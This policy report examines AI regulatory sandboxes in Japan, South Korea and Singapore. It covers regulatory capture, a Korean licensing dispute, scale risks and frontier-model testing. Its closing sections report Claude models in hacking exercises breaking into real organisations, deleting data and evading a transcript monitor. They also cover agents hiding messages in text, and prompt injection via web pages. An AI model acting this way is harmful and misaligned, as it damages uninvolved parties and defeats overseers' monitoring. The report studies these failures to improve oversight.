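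### Four routes to capture

The most common route to capture is the regulator's reliance on the firm for information. A company that has built an AI product knows more about it than officials do, and it often writes the final report. If this reliance were distorting the regulator's judgement, new rules would adopt the firm's own measures and thresholds, officials would rarely find faults the firm had not already disclosed, and independent tests of the product would give worse results than the trial.

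Some authorities, such as Singapore's IMDA, also have a mandate to promote the industry they oversee. Japan's law on reviewing rules after a trial mentions only loosening them. South Korea protects officials from discipline when they act proactively on sandbox applications, which probably encourages approval. If such agencies were putting promotion ahead of protection, they would set looser conditions than a pure safety regulator sets for a similar product, and would judge trials by investment and jobs.

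Officials may also be reluctant to end a start-up's trial if a minister has praised the firm as proof that the sandbox works, because doing so would be embarrassing. Signs of this would be extensions granted without new evidence, and a milder response to a fault in a sandbox firm than to the same fault elsewhere. Repeated extensions alone are weak evidence of favouritism in South Korea, where firms often need them because changes to the law are late.

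Finally, participants may gain advantages over their competitors, such as a head start or a say in the permanent rules. If so, sandbox graduates would win licences more often than equally qualified outsiders, and later applicants would wait longer or face harsher terms for the same product. A regulator such as MAS picks firms likely to succeed, so a high success rate among graduates does not by itself show favouritism.

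### Privilege, weaker protection and a safe image

In *The Sandbox Paradox*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, an American research centre that favours free markets, Knight and Mitchell worry mainly about privilege. They warn that the government may strengthen some companies at the expense of others, that customers and investors may be unable to tell a good product from one propped up by official support, and that firms and regulators may start trading favours.

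They still think sandboxes can be worth having. As remedies, they propose that regulators admit as many qualified firms as possible, set clear terms at the start, keep trials no longer than necessary and publish detailed findings. Regulators should also make clear that staying out of a sandbox is no cause for suspicion.

Another of their proposals, letting third parties such as industry groups manage entry for their members, could backfire. It would prevent a regulator from picking its favourites, but industry groups have favourites too. The Korean Veterinary Medical Association, for example, opposed AI4Pet's diagnostic software and would have been very unlikely to judge its entry neutrally.

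Hilary Allen, an American law professor, argues in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2019) that a sandbox encourages innovation partly by weakening consumer protection, and that countries competing for financial technology firms may weaken it further.

How far this applies to the three Asian countries depends on which rules a scheme relaxes. Most Japanese trials leave every safeguard in place. Customers in Singapore's Sandbox Express lose some safeguards, including access to the national dispute centre. In South Korea's ICT sandbox, compulsory insurance and the reversed burden of proof can make it easier for an injured customer to win compensation than under ordinary law.

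Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska, in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance* (2022), argue that sandboxes make firms look safe. They call this "riskwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. The public sees that an authority has accepted a product and assumes that the authority has made it safe, although the trial may have been small or tested something else. IMDA's assurance sandbox makes this mistake more likely because its results are confidential.

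These criticisms are hard to address together because admitting every qualified firm would reduce privilege but expose more customers to trials and associate more products with the regulator. A regulator can meet both concerns only if it has the resources to supervise the extra trials properly.

### Published criteria, committees and the alternative of lobbying

Defenders of sandboxes reply that good design reduces all these dangers. Published criteria make it harder to admit a favoured firm, and open entry lets competitors ask for the same terms. A committee spreads the decision among people with different interests, and a time limit forces the authority to reconsider its decision.

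Each safeguard has a weakness. MAS publishes its criteria, but the requirement to be "innovative" leaves officials plenty of room for judgement. The private experts on South Korea's ICT committee may have ties to the industry. Time limits do little if renewal is routine. South Korea's faster procedure for products similar to approved ones protects better against privilege because it shortens the first firm's head start.

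The best argument made by defenders of sandboxes is that without them, firms would still want rules changed, and many would lobby ministers in private. A sandbox at least produces an application, a set of conditions and an end date. Lobbying also tends to favour whoever is already powerful, as when South Korea's taxi industry helped bring about the law that ended TADA's van service.

But a firm that uses a sandbox can still lobby privately. Private lobbying is also not the only alternative to a sandbox, since a government could hold regular consultation meetings, as Germany's financial regulators did, and publish the minutes.

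### What anyone has measured

Nearly all of this debate rests on argument rather than measurement. The closest evidence concerns the claim that sandboxes make products look safe. One of the two British studies found funding gains, and some firms told Fahy that they valued reputation. Both findings are consistent with admission sending a signal, but that signal may be accurate. To show riskwashing, a researcher would have to find that the sandbox makes people think a product is safer than its record justifies. One way would be to show the same product to two groups of customers, one with the sandbox label and one without, and then compare their beliefs with the product's record of complaints and losses.

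No comparable measurement of leniency exists. Measuring it would require comparing how a regulator treated the same kind of fault in sandbox firms and in similar firms outside, including cases where it took no action. Interviews with officials, like those in Norway, cannot show how often a conflict between their roles changes a decision. The evidence for capture, and for the safeguards against it, therefore comes mostly from individual cases.

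### Lucentblock and the two licences

One such case is Lucentblock, a South Korean platform for small shares in buildings. It was still operating under an extension of its 2021 sandbox exemption when permanent rules arrived. *Pioneer to outsider* (Lee, 2026) reports that Lucentblock attracted 500,000 customers and raised about 30 billion won (22.7 million US dollars) through the platform.

In September 2025, South Korea's financial regulator announced a permanent licence for platforms that trade fractional investments. The Financial Services Commission's *FSC Plans to Issue New License for Fractional Investment Trading Platform Services* (2025) set a maximum of two licences, on the grounds that gathering buyers and sellers on few platforms produces better prices and makes products easier to compare. An outside committee would score the applicants, with extra credit for consortia, brokers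 specialising in smaller firms and applicants able to launch quickly.

Lucentblock had two rivals, both consortia. The Korea Exchange, the main stock exchange, led KDX, and Nextrade, a newer trading platform, led NXT. On 13 February 2026 the regulator gave both consortia preliminary approval. NXT scored 750, KDX 725 and Lucentblock 653.

The regulator normally gives only a short reason for such decisions. Park reports in *Fractional investment license mentioned by President Lee* that this time it published 19 pages. The regulator found that Lucentblock had much less capital than its rivals and uncertain plans for raising more. It acknowledged the firm's experience of running a platform, but found its long-term strategy, internal rules and grasp of the law inadequate. It also objected that the largest shareholder and related parties held 51 per cent, which made Lucentblock look more like one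 person's company than a consortium.

Lucentblock had begun protesting before the decision. At a January press conference, its chief executive, Huh Se-young, described feeling "abandoned after serving as a government test case", according to The Korea Times' *Gov't faces backlash over STO exchange licensing amid startup exclusion concerns* (2026). Huh alleged that Nextrade had discussed investing in Lucentblock, obtained financial data and business plans under a confidentiality agreement, and then applied for the licence itself. Nextrade denied receiving confidential information or copying anything.

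Other complaints concerned the winners themselves. Korea Economic Daily's *STO license dominated by former regulators* reports Huh's claim that both the Korea Exchange and Nextrade employed former officials of the financial regulator as executives. Huh also said that the Korea Exchange had held permission to run a market in such securities for more than two years without a single trade. According to Asia Business Daily, that permission also came from the sandbox, so Lucentblock was not the only applicant to have been in it.

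The regulator answered that a place in the sandbox guarantees neither a licence nor exclusive rights, and that an earlier proposal to let sandbox firms continue operating automatically had been left out of the law. It also said that its criteria had favoured start-ups. Bizhankook's *Two-Way Race for Fractional Investment OTC Exchange* reports that the scoring committee found too little objective evidence of the alleged theft to take it into account. The regulator nevertheless approved NXT on the condition that the final licence review would stop if the competition authority opened a formal investigation.

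In June the competition authority rejected the allegation. Herald Business, relying on Nextrade and industry sources, reported that the authority had concluded that the material from Lucentblock was not technology and that there was no confirmed evidence that Nextrade had used it. Both consortia applied for final licences on 10 August. They hoped to open their markets by the end of the year, according to Kim (2026), *Will the OTC Exchange for Fractional Investment Launch This Year*.

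Lucentblock has suspended new transactions and now only pays dividends and manages existing assets. At the time of the February decision, about 45,000 investors had some 25 billion won in its products, or roughly 560,000 won each. The regulator had planned for this by allowing the securities to move to the new exchanges once they open. If Lucentblock does not obtain a separate licence to issue securities, a broker and trust companies will manage and sell the buildings and pay the investors, according to Financial News' *OTC trading of fractional investments nears launch* (2026).

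### Insiders, incumbents or neither

The award is poor evidence that the regulator favours firms in its sandbox. Lucentblock had spent almost five years in the scheme and came last. The regulator did not protect its own success story, despite pressure to do so. President Lee Jae-myung raised the fairness of licensing at a cabinet meeting, and the regulator postponed the decision twice.

Sandbox graduates were also on both sides of the dispute. Musicow, which sells shares in music royalties and had also been through the sandbox, was a leading member of NXT. Financial News' *Delay in Licensing Tokenized Securities Exchanges* (2026) reports that Musicow objected to Lucentblock presenting itself as the only start-up that stood for innovation. An industry official complained of reverse discrimination, because the SMEs ministry had supported Lucentblock while other start-ups had formed consortia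 as the authorities wanted. Hana Securities had invested in Lucentblock and was also a major shareholder in NXT.

There is a stronger case that the process favoured incumbents. The scoring rewarded capital and institutional governance, which large financial firms have and start-ups usually lack. The new licence requires at least 6 billion won in capital and eight IT specialists, whereas a firm that only issues such securities needs 1 billion won and two specialists. Because the regulator allowed only two winners, an applicant could meet every minimum and still lose to richer rivals.

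However, an exchange needs more capital than a start-up selling shares in buildings it has selected itself, because it has to keep trading during a crisis and handle products from many issuers. A securities industry official quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Despite the controversy, FSC sticks to its 'fractional exchange' decision* said the aim was to choose an organisation that could be trusted with the market, not the most innovative company. Lucentblock's years without a financial incident are relevant to that choice but not decisive, since it had never run a market of this kind.

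The result helped incumbents, but that does not prove the regulator intended to help them. The regulator published the limit of two and the credit for consortia before applications opened, so it did not invent them after seeing the bids. Huh objects that the regulator announced the limit in a briefing, without a formal vote of its nine members. That may be a serious procedural fault, but it does not show whom the limit was meant to benefit. A firm with former officials in executive posts has an opportunity for influence, but their presence does not prove that the firm used it.

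Better evidence would be a record of the regulator's contacts with all three applicants while it was drafting the criteria. It would also help to have a second committee score the bids without knowing who submitted them. The finding on ownership deserves a separate check because Lucentblock disputes it, saying that its second-largest shareholder is an association of outside investors in which Huh has no stake. But Lucentblock finished 72 points behind KDX, so correcting that item alone might not change the result.

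Pressure to rescue a sandbox graduate has since grown. In August, Park Yong-jin, vice-chairman of the presidential Regulatory Reform Committee, argued that firms that had proved themselves in the sandbox should get another chance to compete, and promised to discuss this with the regulator's vice-chairman. Money Today's *Give Lucent Block a Chance to Try Again* (2026) also reports that a ruling-party lawmaker asked for another application round. In the autumn, seven lawmakers from both main camps raised the case in parliament's annual audit.

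Huh says Lucentblock wants a fair chance to apply, not special treatment. But Huh also claims a special law was meant to give successful sandbox firms exclusive operating rights. If so, the law would create the kind of privilege that Knight and Mitchell warn about. A further licensing round open to any qualified firm would be easier to defend. According to Bloomingbit, the regulator has said that a consultative body will consider whether to grant additional licences.

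Much of the dispute arises because nobody settled in 2021 what a firm could expect if its trial went well. Hwang Seok-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, told Asia Business Daily that sandbox periods should be shorter and renewals much stricter. A shorter period would give a firm less time to gather customers and political allies before the regulator decides, but it would also force sound businesses to close sooner if parliament were late in passing the law. A regulator could avoid some of these problems by stating how it will award permanent licences when it admits a firm, and by making the firm set aside money for an orderly closure.

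### Findings written with the firm

Singapore's AI Agents Sandbox raises the problem of reliance on the firm more directly, because Google and three public bodies jointly wrote the findings on Google's own agent. Joint authorship is useful because Google's engineers know how the agent works. They can explain a failure that outsiders would only notice, and they can stop officials from publishing a technical mistake.

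Google had a commercial interest in the conclusions, so findings that go against that interest are easier to believe than favourable ones, which need more support. One such unfavourable finding is that the agent entered personal details that a form did not require. CSA concludes in its summary that agents can "reliably" test the safety of chatbots at scale, but adds that the approach is not entirely free of errors. An error rate and the number of tests behind it would let readers judge whether the approach is reliable.

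Two of the recommendations also relate to Google's business. The partners call for open standards so that agents from different companies can work together, and their example is Google's own Agent2Agent protocol. They also say deployers and users should share responsibility for security with the developer. Both recommendations may be sound, but a competitor might have named another protocol, and a consumer group might have placed more of the responsibility on the developer.

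None of this is evidence that Google bent the agencies' judgement. To find that out, someone would have to compare the published report with what the agencies' staff would have written alone. A few safeguards would make the comparison possible, or make it less necessary:

- Before the trial, the agencies publish the tests they plan to run and what will count as a failure, so that nobody can drop an awkward result unnoticed.
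- Agency staff or an outside laboratory mark the results and keep the logs.
- Google may correct errors and remove trade secrets, but the agencies write the conclusions and publish a list of the changes it asked for.
- The agencies run the same tasks on a competitor's agent.
- The report states who paid for what, and whether any of the agencies is a customer of the firm or may become one.

The competitor's agent would be especially useful for distinguishing faults in Google's product from faults in AI agents generally. It would also make it harder for one company's design to become the model for national guidance.

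A firm that takes part voluntarily can refuse such terms. Unlike MAS and LTA, the agencies working with Google had no permission that they could deny the company if it refused. They still had some room to bargain, because Google wanted to test its agent on real government services with a public partner. At the least, they could ask for something that would be only a small burden on Google, a short statement, written by the agencies alone, of what they concluded and where they disagreed with the company.

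## Risks that appear only at large scale

The limits that make a sandbox trial safe also stop some dangers from appearing, so even an impartial regulator with access to every log would miss them. Products can pose these dangers without being especially capable. If only a few hundred people may use a product, a failure that happens once in a million uses will probably not happen during the trial. A trial in one hospital can't show what happens when a thousand hospitals depend on the same AI model, and a few AI agents can't overload a service as a million might. The trial also leaves out fraudsters and others who would misuse the product, because participants have given their names and their consent.

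### What a trial without accidents proves

If each use has the same independent probability p of causing harm, the probability that n uses cause none is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, a regulator can rule out any p that would make such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate it can't rule out is the solution of:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The same rule gives the limit of one incident every 3,300 kilometres for Singapore's driverless shuttles.

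Suppose 2,000 people each use a medical chatbot 50 times during a trial, and nobody comes to harm. Those 100,000 uses rule out rates above about 3 harms per 100,000 uses. If the public then uses it 10 million times a day, it could harm 300 people a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the firm can't tell from the trial. To rule out more than one harm a day at that scale, the firm would need 30 million uses without harm, or 300 trials of the same size.

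The calculation treats every use as a separate piece of evidence, which is generous. One patient may ask about the same illness fifty times, in the same words, and get the same good answer. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of uses per person and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two uses by the same person. With 50 uses each and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is:

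1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9

The 100,000 uses then provide as much information as about 17,000 independent ones, so the limit rises to 17.7 harms per 100,000 uses, or about 1,770 a day.

That correlation is an assumption, and a trial with no harm gives no way to measure it. The division is only a rule of thumb for events this rare. With the same correlation, the beta-binomial model, in which each person has their own rate of harm, gives about 860 a day. Both figures assume that people use the chatbot equally often, that later users resemble those in the trial, that the product stays the same and that somebody notices every harm. If people notice only half the harms, the limit doubles.

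A regulator can learn more from a small sample by measuring how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that estimates the probability of a harmful answer to each test question, then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the risk over a much larger number of questions. Counting failures alone would not distinguish a question with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful answer from one with a one-in-a-billion chance if both produced safe answers in the trial.

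The forecast's accuracy depends on how closely the test questions match those that people ask later. The paper suggests taking questions from past use or from small beta tests, so a sandbox trial could supply realistic questions even if nothing goes wrong in it. Testers can also search for prompts that make a model fail, but they may find failures too rare to happen in practice, or miss common ones.

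### One fault in many copies

A trial can correctly estimate the average rate of failure without showing how many failures would happen at once. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each use a chatbot with a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down on any given day. If the chatbots fail independently, about one hospital has a breakdown each day, and its neighbours can help. If they all fail together because they run on the same foundation model, the average is the same, but about once every 1,000 days every hospital has a breakdown at the same time.

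Suppose 20 of these hospitals take part in a 180-day trial. If breakdowns are independent, the trial has a 97 per cent chance of showing at least one. If they are shared, the chance is only 16 per cent, because 20 hospitals then provide no more information than one. Adding hospitals would not raise that chance, so the trial would have to run longer.

Shared faults also weaken the checks that people build into AI products. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents built on one model share its blind spots and may reach a false consensus. If a firm has a second copy of the model review the first copy's answers, the two can agree on a wrong dose. A trial that counts their agreement as success would then overstate the product's safety.

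The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses correlated failures in systems made up of several agents. It finds limited evidence of them in deployed systems so far, but predicts that the risk will grow as such systems become more common. Regulators could at least find out how many products on the market depend on the same foundation model by keeping a register of the model each product uses. The case studies from Singapore's assurance sandbox already name the model under each application.

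### Agents that fail only together

AI agents can each work as intended and still cause harm as a group. For example, an agent might look for a free hospital appointment by checking the booking site every ten seconds. In a trial with 100 users, the site would receive ten requests a second, which it could probably handle. With a million users, it would receive 100,000 a second, and nobody could book an appointment.

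*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports simulations of 15 such failures. The researchers kept each agent's role, instructions and goals fixed and varied only the conditions of interaction, such as which agents could communicate, which one appeared to have authority and what the agents stood to gain. They repeated each set-up several times and judged the outcome by a measure chosen in advance. This design works well for separating faults in the group from faults in its members. The failures included agents taking too much of a shared resource, hiding messages inside ordinary text and gradually changing the meaning of a message as they passed it on.

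A trial with one agent can easily miss errors that accumulate as agents pass messages to each other. An agent that preserves a message's meaning 99 per cent of the time looks reliable on its own, but if 20 such agents pass a message along a chain and make their mistakes independently, it arrives intact only about 82 per cent of the time.

Safety measures for single agents may not be enough. *EAIR* (2026), a paper on agents inside companies, cites a study of 15 group failures, which arose with non-trivial frequency despite safeguards on the individual agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that nobody can predict the dangers of interaction from tests of single agents. That conclusion is too strong for the message chain, where multiplication gives a fair estimate, but more convincing for collusion, which needs at least two agents.

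A failure involving several agents is also difficult to investigate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that agents tend to treat requests from other agents as authorised, and that there may be no single record of everything that happened. In a sandbox, a firm can hand over its own agent's logs, but the instruction that caused the harm may be in the logs of a company outside the trial.

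It is uncertain how much these failures matter outside the laboratory, because the simulations show that they can happen but not how often they will. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant feared that people would lose track of millions of interacting agents, while another thought that proper controls could prevent agents from coordinating cyberattacks. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes research on the subject as just beginning. It also distinguishes sudden catastrophes from slow damage to society. A six-month trial would be unlikely to detect the slow damage, even with many agents.

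### People whom no trial recruits

Criminals have little reason to attack a small trial. If an attack on an AI agent costs $100,000 to prepare and earns $1 per victim, it loses money with 2,000 users but is very profitable with 10 million. A trial without attacks therefore provides almost no evidence about attacks after launch, and the 3/n rule doesn't help because the attack rate rises with the number of users. Testers can simulate attacks, as the partners in Singapore's AI Agents Sandbox did by hiding instructions on web pages, but only the attacks they think of.

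Ordinary people can cause the same problem without intending to. A firm may test its product on sober adults during the day and later sell it to people who use it drunk late at night, as happened with Japan's electric scooters.

### Electric scooters after legalisation

Japan's campus trials, which helped lead to the 2022 law, had few of the conditions that later caused trouble. Luup admitted only students, staff and other members of Yokohama National University aged 18 or over, according to the Cabinet Secretariat. At Kyushu University, mobby ride used satellite positioning to keep speeds below 18 km/h. It also took out insurance and opened a complaints hotline, as its certified plan required. The Cabinet Secretariat reports that the companies checked safety by questionnaire, a method that can record whether 20 km/h feels too fast but can't measure how often riders will hit cars.

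The public-road stage was larger and produced better data. Japan's economy ministry required Luup to record speeds and report accidents to the authorities (METI, 2022). Scooters could not exceed 15 km/h, and the operating area could not include very busy roads. The ministry later extended the project to June 2023 and to more cities, including Nagoya and Kobe, but riders still needed a licence (METI, 2023).

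Since July 2023, people aged 16 or over have been able to ride without one. In the following six months, police recorded 85 accidents, almost as many as the 88 in the previous three years and five months, according to the South China Morning Post's *Japan's e-scooter accidents jump 6-fold after easing rules*. The figures for the first two full years come from the government's 2026 traffic safety white paper and police slides from May 2025:

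| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents involving the new class of scooter | 338 | 386 |
| Collisions with cars and other four-wheeled vehicles | 114 | 168 |
| Accidents with no other party | 100 | 87 |
| Collisions with bicycles | 54 | 57 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 52 | 56 |
| Accidents in which the rider had been drinking | 51 | 43 |
| Traffic offences by riders | 41,246 | 37,185 |

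These totals do not show that scooters became more dangerous per kilometre, because scooter use was probably growing quickly. Downloads of one sharing company's app rose from 2.4 million by March 2024 to 4.3 million by February 2025. The number of recorded offences also depends on how hard the police look for them, as well as on how people ride. About 10 per cent of those hurt in scooter accidents in 2024 died or were seriously injured, roughly the same share as in bicycle accidents.

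Scooter collisions with four-wheeled vehicles rose by 47 per cent in 2025, while all other scooter accidents together fell slightly. Drinking was a factor in 15 per cent of scooter accidents in 2024, against 0.6 per cent for bicycles, and 35 of the 51 scooter accidents involving drinking happened between midnight and six in the morning. Scooter accidents that year also hurt 110 people who were not riding a scooter, seven of them seriously.

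A larger trial would have caught some of these problems. If it had involved a hundredth of the riding in 2024, with the same mix of riders, roads and hours, police would have recorded about 410 offences. These would have included some 250 for riding in the wrong part of the road or on the pavement, and almost 100 for ignoring traffic lights. The organisers would have known within weeks that many riders did not understand or follow the rules.

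The same trial would have taught them much less about crashes. It would have had three or four accidents on average, only one of them with a car, and that is too few to reveal a trend. It would have had about a 1 per cent chance of including the only death of 2024, a man in his sixties who was not wearing a helmet when he fell from a rented vehicle in Okinawa.

The organisers would have needed the right conditions more than a large trial to discover drunk riding. They could have rented out scooters near bars at night and had staff at the parking points check riders' breath. Daytime rides by university members would not have revealed the problem, however many there were.

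### Expanding in stages

One remedy is to let a product grow in steps and require a good record at each step before the next. If the medical chatbot's first 100,000 uses cause no harm, the regulator could allow a million more. Those would harm about 30 people at the highest rate still consistent with the first stage. If they harm nobody, that upper limit falls to roughly 3 per million uses, at which a further stage of 10 million uses would again harm about 30 people. If that stage also causes no harm, the limit at full scale is about 3 harms a day instead of 300. These figures assume that uses are independent and the product doesn't change, so a firm that replaces its foundation model may have to repeat some stages.

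All three countries have expanded trials in steps, at least for machines. In Japan, mobby ride planned a one-day test ride, then a month on a fixed route, then three months across part of the campus, according to the Cabinet Secretariat. South Korea did the same with its wireless charging trial, and Singapore with its driverless shuttles.

The size of the last step matters most. Japan had allowed only licensed riders in selected cities, then in a single day it opened riding to almost everyone aged 16 or over nationwide. It could have allowed unlicensed riders in a few cities first, although that would have needed another exemption.

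### Simulating what a trial cannot include

Simulation can expose a product to crowds, attackers and rare combinations of events without putting anyone in danger. A regulator could run 10,000 copies of the appointment agent on a replica of the booking site and add more until the site failed. It could also shut down a simulated foundation model and see which services stopped working. The regulator would learn more about the dangers of interaction and shared faults from these tests than from a slightly larger live trial.

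The weakness of simulation is that simulated people do only what their designers expect. A designer who had not thought of drunk riders, for example, would not have included them.

Japan and Singapore already use simple forms of simulation. Japan's mobby ride trial used university grounds as a mock road, and Singapore's AI testing programmes use planted website faults and prepared questions. Neither example came close to simulating a large number of agents from different companies. South Korea's planned sandbox would suit such a test, since officials there choose the subject and recruit the firms.

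### Reports after exit and the power to stop

Some dangers will appear only after launch, so regulators need to keep receiving reports after the trial ends. Japan learned about drunk scooter riders from its police statistics. In November 2024, the police asked operators to do more about drinking, helmets and riders' knowledge of the rules. Operators had already posted staff at parking points in nightlife districts around New Year and closed some points at Halloween. After the request, they added questions on pedestrian crossings and traffic lights to the mandatory customer test. In May 2025, the police reported that operators were still considering whether to post more guards, stop some rentals and test riders' breath. Accidents involving drink fell from 51 to 43 the next year, an encouraging drop that could be due to chance.

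Luup's scheme for suspending customers who broke traffic rules relied on customers to report themselves until the company arranged to receive police information with riders' consent, according to VOI's *Japanese Electric Scooter Company Requires User Approval For Information On Violations*. Japan's evaluation committee, which discusses finished trials, reviewed the scooter trials in October 2020, according to the minutes in the Cabinet Secretariat's *第17回 革新的事業活動評価委員会* (2020), but this was almost three years before unlicensed riders began riding on the streets.

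South Korea's cabinet approved an amendment in December 2025 that would let authorities demand data after a special zone expires. In Singapore, firms that leave the MAS sandbox with a full licence come under ordinary financial supervision.

AI incidents need a more deliberate reporting system than scooter accidents do. Police come to a road accident because someone is hurt in public, but a patient who receives a wrong dose may never learn that a chatbot suggested it. Reports should name the foundation model and its version so that officials can recognise the same fault in different products. Officials also need to know how many times the products were used to calculate the rate of incidents.

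Reports prevent further harm only if someone can act on them. Authorities in all three countries can end at least some trials early, but these powers apply only during the trial. After a product leaves the sandbox, the regulator's powers depend on the law that then applies to the product. Once Japan had legalised scooters for everyone, it no longer had a single permission it could withdraw. IMDA does not grant firms in its assurance sandbox any permission that it could withdraw.

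How quickly a regulator acts matters too. If a chatbot harms 300 people a day and the regulator takes a week to stop it, 2,100 people will be harmed. Stopping a widely used model can also cause harm, because a thousand hospitals may lose a tool their staff rely on. A trial is a good time to prepare for this. The regulator can have the hospital switch the chatbot off for a day, without warning the staff, and see whether they can still work safely.

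## Risks that appear only in the most capable models

The dangers of scale depend on how many copies of a product are in use. A frontier model can be dangerous even in a single copy if it can break into protected computer systems, help someone make a weapon or deceive the people supervising it. To reveal such an ability, a sandbox would need four things:

- the model itself, and not only a product built on it;
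- testers who can draw out the model's full abilities;
- an environment that contains the model, so that the test harms nobody outside;
- behaviour under test that matches behaviour in use.

Without the model, skilled testers or realistic behaviour, a trial that finds nothing proves very little. Without containment, the trial can cause the harm that the regulator wanted to prevent. No scheme in the three countries meets all four conditions:

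| Condition | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | No trial appears to have tested a foundation model | KT's and Naver's approvals covered phone notices, not their models | The assurance sandbox excludes foundation models; Google supplied an agent for a separate trial |
| Skilled testers | Firms run their own trials | Firms run their own trials | Specialists, but they test applications |
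| Containment | Fences, campuses and limits on participants | Conditions on place and scale, and special zones | The assurance sandbox provides no test environment |
| Realistic behaviour | Real users, usually for a few months | Real customers, for up to four years | Mostly prepared questions |

South Korea does best at observing realistic behaviour because its trials are long and involve real customers. Singapore does best on testers' expertise. IMDA wants testing firms to have experience with methods such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and expects them to know the difference between testing an application and testing the underlying model.

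### Why an application reveals little about its model

A developer might build a hospital chatbot by giving a foundation model a set of guidelines to answer from and telling it to keep to the subject. Testers who ask the chatbot about doses cannot tell from its answers whether the same model could break into the hospital's network if someone gave it the right software, a day to work and no content filters.

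If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer in such a test, the model can clearly produce one. If it gives only safe answers, the reason could be a lack of ability, the developer's instructions, a filter or an unskilled tester, and it is impossible to tell which from the results alone.

Model filters interfered with even the mild safety tests in Singapore's AI Agents Sandbox, and removing them usually requires the developer's help. A serious test of a model's hacking ability needs a version without those filters, which few developers would give to a contractor working for a hospital.

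### Models that never reach the market

Firms apply to a sandbox because they want to sell a product, so a developer that keeps its most capable model for its own staff has no reason to apply.

In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and that the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some people think the companies should stop training new ones.

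The sources are anonymous, so their claims about control are hard to check. The gap in ability is easier to confirm because some results are public. For example, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Developers also keep models internal for ordinary reasons. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company called it one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A scheme triggered by market entry would not cover models like this one, even if every developer thought its models safe.

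Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a company is using a model internally. A model with aims its developers did not intend might run without authorisation inside the company or tamper with its successor. Apollo, which tests models for such behaviour, adds that much depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A test of the finished product would come too late to address the risks during internal use and would not examine the company's procedures.

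Apollo gives the example of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo says that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

Some people consider it a compromise for companies to keep their strongest models internal and sell products that draw on them. Those products could enter a sandbox in Seoul or Singapore, but testers would still not have access to the models.

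### Hacking tests that reached real companies

The best evidence on containment comes from tests in which it failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems without permission. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional target's computer and find hidden information. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. All four exercises came from the same outside firm, which Anthropic had named as Irregular in its first account in July.

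In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded its user data in bulk and deleted records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to find a way to abandon its task.

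The fourth model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. It broke into an outside system but stopped when it realised that the system was real. Its stopping may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same incident. Because the model was internal, a scheme that applies only once a model enters the market would not have covered it.

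These incidents are evidence both for and against testing, because the exercises revealed behaviour that Anthropic's pre-release audits had missed. Those audits had never included a hacking exercise that couldn't be solved within the permitted area and that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where its products also have safeguards that it switched off for the tests. But a user who removed the safeguards from a stolen or openly available model would lose that protection.

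The exercises also harmed organisations that had not agreed to take part. Sandbox operators obtain consent from the people they can identify in advance, and nobody could have identified these victims. South Korea's compulsory insurance would help in such a case only if it covered people and companies that do not use the product, including those abroad.

The exercises also did not reveal the behaviour promptly. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The company's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. It later searched about 481 million transcripts, using software to select 9.2 million for Claude to check more closely. That search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. A regulator supervising tests on this scale would need automated monitors that run during the tests.

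Monitors can also fail. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation in its written reasoning. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour.

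### Finding the right conditions

The three incidents in the first search involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic then recreated the conditions in a simulation with an impossible task and a realistic but fake internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 per cent, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent.

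These percentages come from an automated tester that was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often such conditions arise outside a test, so the percentages do not estimate how often the models would cause harm in use. But the contrast with one in 23,500 shows the value of skilled testers, because a trial with thousands of routine tasks could miss behaviour that appears in most runs once someone has found the right conditions.

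The original runs also lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A question-and-answer test, like those used for a hospital chatbot, would have been too short for the models to get that far.

### The conflict between containment and realism

Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents. A frontier sandbox therefore clearly needs isolation, but isolation also removes much of what a model would encounter in use.

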